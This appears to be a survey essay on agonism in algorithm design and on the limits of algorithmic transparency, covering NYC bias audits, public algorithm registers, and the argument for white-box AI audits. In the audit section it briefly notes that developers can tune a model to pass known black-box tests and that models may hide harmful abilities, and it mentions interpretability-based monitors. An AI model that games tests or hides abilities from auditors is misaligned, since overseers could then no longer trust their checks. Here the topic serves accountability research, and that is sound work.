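Crooks and Currie (2021) reached a similar position independently in *Numbers will not save us*, which doesn't cite Crawford's paper. They work from Mouffe and the design scholar Carl DiSalvo, on whom Crawford also drew. They worry that poor and minority communities have to keep documenting harms the state already knows about. Their "agonistic data practices" use data to rouse a community instead of persuading officials. For instance, the Youth Justice Coalition in Los Angeles compiled a list of people killed by police and added accounts from relatives and witnesses, including one that contradicted the police description of an "angry mob". This project had a lasting group and a public grievance, which the *Time* prank lacked. But Crooks and Currie, too, use "agonistic" loosely. They describe right-wing populists who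 mobilise against "enemies" as practising an extreme form of agonistic politics, which is antagonism by Mouffe's definition.

Jaton and Vinck, sociologists of science at the University of Lausanne, come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Crawford in *Politicizing algorithms by other means* (2022). They find no clear lines of confrontation around algorithms. Critics raised the alarm, and lawmakers went straight to drafting rules such as the EU's AI Act, then only a proposal, without people ever sorting themselves into allies and adversaries. They suggest that bias can't be an adversary, and that it is hard to fight the big technology companies while using their products every day.

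The two views are more compatible than they look. Crawford found minor conflicts, such as a prank on a magazine, which don't leave behind the lasting opposing groups that Jaton and Vinck were looking for. Jaton and Vinck propose finding such groups by watching how people make algorithms. In the computer science laboratory they describe, researchers with a budget of about €1,000 hired some 300 online workers to mark up the images that would define what a new algorithm had to detect. Those workers might have a grievance that complaints about "bias" would never reveal.

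### Building for disagreement

Several researchers have taken up agonism as a design ideal. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) called for "agonistic machine learning" and argued that privacy should protect what no computer can calculate about a person. If she is right, no single model of a person should be treated as final. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) applies the same political theory to training designers and warns that merely inviting disagreement into a project can end in tokenism.

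In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) quote Crawford's question about bringing agonism to algorithms and try to answer it by building an image generator that shows users competing interpretations of a request before it draws anything. They started from the controversy in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which had added racial diversity to pictures where it made no historical sense, including pictures of Nazi soldiers.

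The program searches Wikipedia for pages related to the request and ranks them by how contested they are, measured as the number of edits divided by the number of different editors. A language model then reads sections of the 20 most contested pages and writes descriptions meant to challenge the picture an average person would have in mind, each with a source and a short justification. The user picks a description, and can edit it, before getting any images.

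Shaw and colleagues compared this with three other interfaces. Twenty-nine students each made a collage of ten images on a subject such as "World War II" or "a middle-class person", and then improved it with each interface in turn. The researchers recorded how often a student added an image she had already intended to make.

| Interface | What it did with the request | Added images the student already intended |
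|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Drew it as written | 98% |
| Diverse | Rewrote it to specify varied ancestry and gender | 95% |
| Reformulative | Suggested more detailed versions | 90% |
| Agonistic | Offered contested interpretations | 67% |

One student asked for a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence, expecting white men around a table, and got a suggestion based on Haiti's declaration. The student had forgotten that other countries had such declarations. The Diverse interface, by contrast, annoyed people. Several rejected its pictures as inaccurate, and students cited diversity as a reason for choosing an image slightly less often than with the baseline. This supports Crawford's view that showing people a dispute works better than settling it for them where they can't see it.

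The evidence is limited, though. All the students came from one university, they always used the baseline first, and the researchers who interviewed them also classified their answers. The agonistic interface was built to challenge people's assumptions, so it was unlikely to change fewer minds than the others. Students also had no other person to disagree with, only opposing views that a language model wrote and that they could dismiss with a click. One student collecting images of "an Arab person" considered a Sudanese Arab, said the picture didn't resonate, and left it out, with no Sudanese Arab there to object.

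## Does seeing inside an algorithm make it accountable?

People who want to control an algorithmic system often start by asking to see how it works. Ananny and Crawford break the reasoning behind this demand into steps: observing the system gives people insights, which add up to knowledge that lets them govern the system and hold its owners accountable. For example, a bank's critics might obtain its credit-scoring formula, find that it penalises certain postcodes, and make the bank change it.

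This reasoning assumes that truth is correspondence to facts. On this view, a system works in some definite way, a true description matches how it works, and every new fact brings observers closer to that description.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford treat Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) as the best illustration of the call for algorithmic transparency. Pasquale objected that search engines, credit bureaus and banks learn more and more about people while keeping their own methods secret. Ananny and Crawford's critique doesn't quite fit him, since he saw transparency as a step towards making these businesses intelligible and also wanted regulators to act on what they found. It applies better to a cruder idea, common in policy, that a government can publish the information and leave the public to act on it.

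### The ten limits

Ananny and Crawford list ten ways in which the reasoning can fail, and suggest what to ask about a system instead.

| Limit of transparency | Example or reason | Question to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| It can be disconnected from power | Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have outlasted calls for openness | Who can afford to be seen and carry on? |
| It can do harm | Exposure would have endangered the people who organised escapes from slavery | Who risks suffering harm, and who risks causing it? |
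| It can hide things on purpose | An organisation prints all its records on reams of paper | Where does the system direct attention when there is too much information? |
| It can create false binaries | WikiLeaks released a whole war archive, while Edward Snowden let journalists select documents | Which kinds and degrees of visibility lead to the result people want? |
| It can put the burden on individuals | Each person has to find, interpret and compare the information | Do people have the motives, skills and associations to oversee the system together? |
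| It does not necessarily build trust | Leonardo da Vinci withheld his submarine designs because he distrusted those who might use them | Who trusts whom, and which parts of that depend on openness? |
| It involves professionals guarding their territory | Tobacco companies used public data to manufacture doubt | Whose expertise counts, and how do they use it? |
| It can put seeing before understanding | Children learn about complex systems by building and changing them | Who can experiment with the system as well as watch it? |
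| It has technical limits | Engineers with full access could not locate the fault in an image-labelling system | Does anyone understand the system well enough to use it, or should nobody build it? |
| It has limits in time | Code and data give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing | Who is responsible for the system at each stage? |

About half of these limits are complaints about bad disclosure. A court can demand searchable files instead of reams of paper, a journalist can remove names, and a regulator can read documents for people who don't have time. The point about trust is even weaker, because people who learn that a system is bad ought to trust it less. The limits involving power, understanding, technical opacity and time are more serious, because they could remain even if a company disclosed everything honestly and in good order.

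### When nobody has to act

Publicity changes behaviour only if the people it exposes can feel shame or be punished. Ananny and Crawford use data brokers as their example, but New York City has since provided a more detailed one.

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and genders. If it selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, and American employment lawyers treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law doesn't forbid any ratio and relies instead on applicants avoiding employers with poor results and employers fearing lawsuits.

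*Null Compliance* (2024), which Metcalf co-wrote, tested the law a few months after it took effect. In late 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Their search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the survey said it didn't apply to them. Metcalf and his co-authors call this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a lawbreaker from an employer with nothing to report, "null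 compliance."

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market did worse. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This looks like selective publication, but the data can't prove it.

Little changed afterwards. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

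The case supports the point about power, but it is a poor test of seeing inside an algorithm, because the public got only a few tables of selection rates. Most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data or internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

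Visibility works better when people can act on what they see. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people for small online tasks, and its design kept workers from sharing information about clients. Turkopticon, a separate site, revealed nothing about Amazon's code but let workers warn each other about bad clients. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* describes how this helped workers act together to get better jobs, and calls transparency "meaningful" only when it connects with people's lives and gives them some way to act.

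### Who is looking, and what can they do?

Ananny and Crawford take their point about understanding from education. Friedrich Froebel, who invented the kindergarten, gave children objects to make patterns with, and the Logo programming language lets children build models of complex systems. A child who can change one part and watch what happens learns more than one who can only look. If the same is true of algorithms, outsiders need more access than a published document provides.

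Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that disclosure leads to accountability only if it reaches a critical audience, meaning people with the expertise and the will to question what they see. Their fieldwork covered eight models used in government and industry. One was the British government's 2050 Calculator, a model of energy and emissions that anyone could inspect. Hardly anyone read the documentation, and the developers felt that the model's openness made people less likely to contest its results. That is only the developers' impression, but the danger is real, because a company could gain trust by publishing code that nobody reads.

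Experts can fail as critics too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified because it used the same type of model itself. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made the office unlikely to ask whether that type of model was a good idea. Even one of Pensim2's developers admitted having no idea how colleagues had derived some of its parameters.

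In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for giving auditors access to the internals of AI models. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a model and read the answers. There are too many possible questions to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal calculations, search them for weaknesses, and train the model further to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability. That is the kind of experiment Ananny and Crawford's educators had in mind.

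Companies object that giving auditors access to their models would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run any test on the company's machines without being able to copy the model. This answers much of the objection, though a determined auditor could still learn things a competitor would pay for.

### Systems their makers can't explain

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas". Ananny and Crawford use this and similar failures to show that full access to a system may not be enough to explain it. The engineers had the design and the code, but could not say precisely where the problem arose.

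Interpretability researchers have since tried to work out what the calculations inside such systems represent. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was turning from complete explanations, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already runs monitors built on these tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

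A decade on, Ananny and Crawford are still right that the builders of these systems can't fully explain them. But a monitor can catch some bad behaviour without a full explanation, so looking inside a system is useful even if it is insufficient. Ananny and Crawford accept this when they grant that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. They are right that looking inside is "always insufficient", but fines, courts and regulators are also insufficient on their own.

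Their replacement question, whether anybody understands a system well enough to use it, is good but hard to answer without looking inside the system.

### Systems that keep changing

Even if a company published its source code, training data and test data, they would show the system only as it was at one point in time. Many systems learn from new data, and platforms keep changing their settings and gaining users. A New York bias audit, for example, may describe a tool that the vendor has since updated.

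Some evidence is never stored. A program might calculate a stand-in for someone's race, use it, and delete it a moment later, so a freedom-of-information request couldn't recover it.

Better records would solve part of this. A proposed German national register of government AI would date and preserve each version of every entry, and a regulator could similarly order companies to log important calculations. Records cannot recreate the crowd of users who shaped a platform's behaviour on a particular day, so some questions about the past will stay unanswered. That is a reason to make disclosure continuous rather than to give up on it.

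### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford want people to look across systems instead of inside them. They call an algorithmic system an "assemblage" because its effects come from the connections between its human and technical parts. They quote Crawford's earlier warning against treating "algorithms as fetishized objects". Someone looking across a hiring tool would ask who bought it, how much weight recruiters give its scores, and where a rejected applicant can complain. The New York law shows why this matters, since two employers with identical models can treat applicants differently.

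*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, examined Avola, a program that helps a city's caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits. Avola applies rules taken from written law, so its logic is fairly easy to see. The researchers asked eight people from the city government, civil society groups and the ombudsmen's offices to map the program and everything around it. Although the group was small and neither developers nor welfare claimants were among the groups consulted, the exercise revealed hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have shown on its own, including wrongly denied benefits and decisions that people could not contest.

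It also depended on disclosure, because the participants started from the register and city staff shared what they knew about the organisation. Looking across a system therefore takes more openness than looking inside it, since the observer needs to know about the people as well as the code. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, in which they include training data, deployment details and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and calls for access to incident reports, decision logs and meeting notes, though a company might be as reluctant to share its meeting notes as its code.

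Ananny and Crawford give a philosophical reason for looking across systems rather than inside them. They draw on pragmatism, the view that ideas become true through their relations with the rest of our experience, and so reject the idea that truth is waiting to be uncovered. But none of their ten limits depends on pragmatism. Someone who thinks truth is correspondence to facts can agree that data brokers ignore criticism or that a snapshot goes out of date. The example of the printed records even seems to require that view, since the organisation can only hide an incriminating fact if there is one. The argument would be stronger without the theory, which gives sceptical readers a reason to reject conclusions they could otherwise accept.

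### What governments put in their registers

Public registers of algorithms are a large-scale test of disclosure. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations. They counted what the entries recorded, then coded the descriptions for what each system did, the office procedures around it, and what was left to human judgement.

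About 86% of the systems in the register were for government employees, and 24.4% of entries did not specify data practices. The entries focused on efficiency and rarely described how staff learned to use a tool or spot its mistakes. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, yet its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. Das and colleagues studied only the register's text, so they can show what it omits, but not how the systems perform or whether better entries would have helped anyone challenge a decision.

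One well-known tool, Chinook, did not appear by name. Immigration officers use it to condense visa applications for faster processing, and lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the immigration department considers Chinook a Microsoft Excel tool and not AI. As in New York, the organisation that has to make the disclosure also decides what it covers. The same study looked at a separate system that sorts visa applications by risk. The department had published an impact assessment for that system, but applicants on Reddit were still trying to work out its logic from one another's results.

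German registers have similar gaps. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) checked two voluntary platforms against a list of transparency goals. One had fields for data protection assessments, but these were empty for every system they analysed. The other gave no information about risk.

Algorithm registers may do more good inside government than outside it. Peljto and colleagues cite Dutch research in which oversight bodies and watchdogs found the entries of limited use, but writing them forced civil servants to consider whether a system was justified and legal. Ananny and Crawford's list doesn't cover this benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone reading the entries.

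Crawford's own later work relies on transparency. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which she, Timnit Gebru and five colleagues first released in 2018, proposes that every dataset come with a document on why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. This fits the critique of the transparency ideal fairly well, because a datasheet has a definite audience, the people deciding whether to use the data, and covers human choices as well as technical details. It is also meant to make creators think about what they are doing, which is why Gebru and colleagues didn't want anyone to automate the writing. It doesn't fit the critique on power, because a company can write an excellent datasheet for a harmful dataset and still sell the dataset. The Dutch and Eurocities standards for algorithm registers have no field for attaching a datasheet.

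### Disclosure with penalties

Newer American laws tie disclosure to enforcement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law defines these developers by computing power and revenue, so they have less room than New York's employers to decide that it doesn't apply to them. However, they still write the frameworks themselves, so a company can make compliance easier by promising little.

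Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how much the auditors will see or what will happen to a company that does badly.
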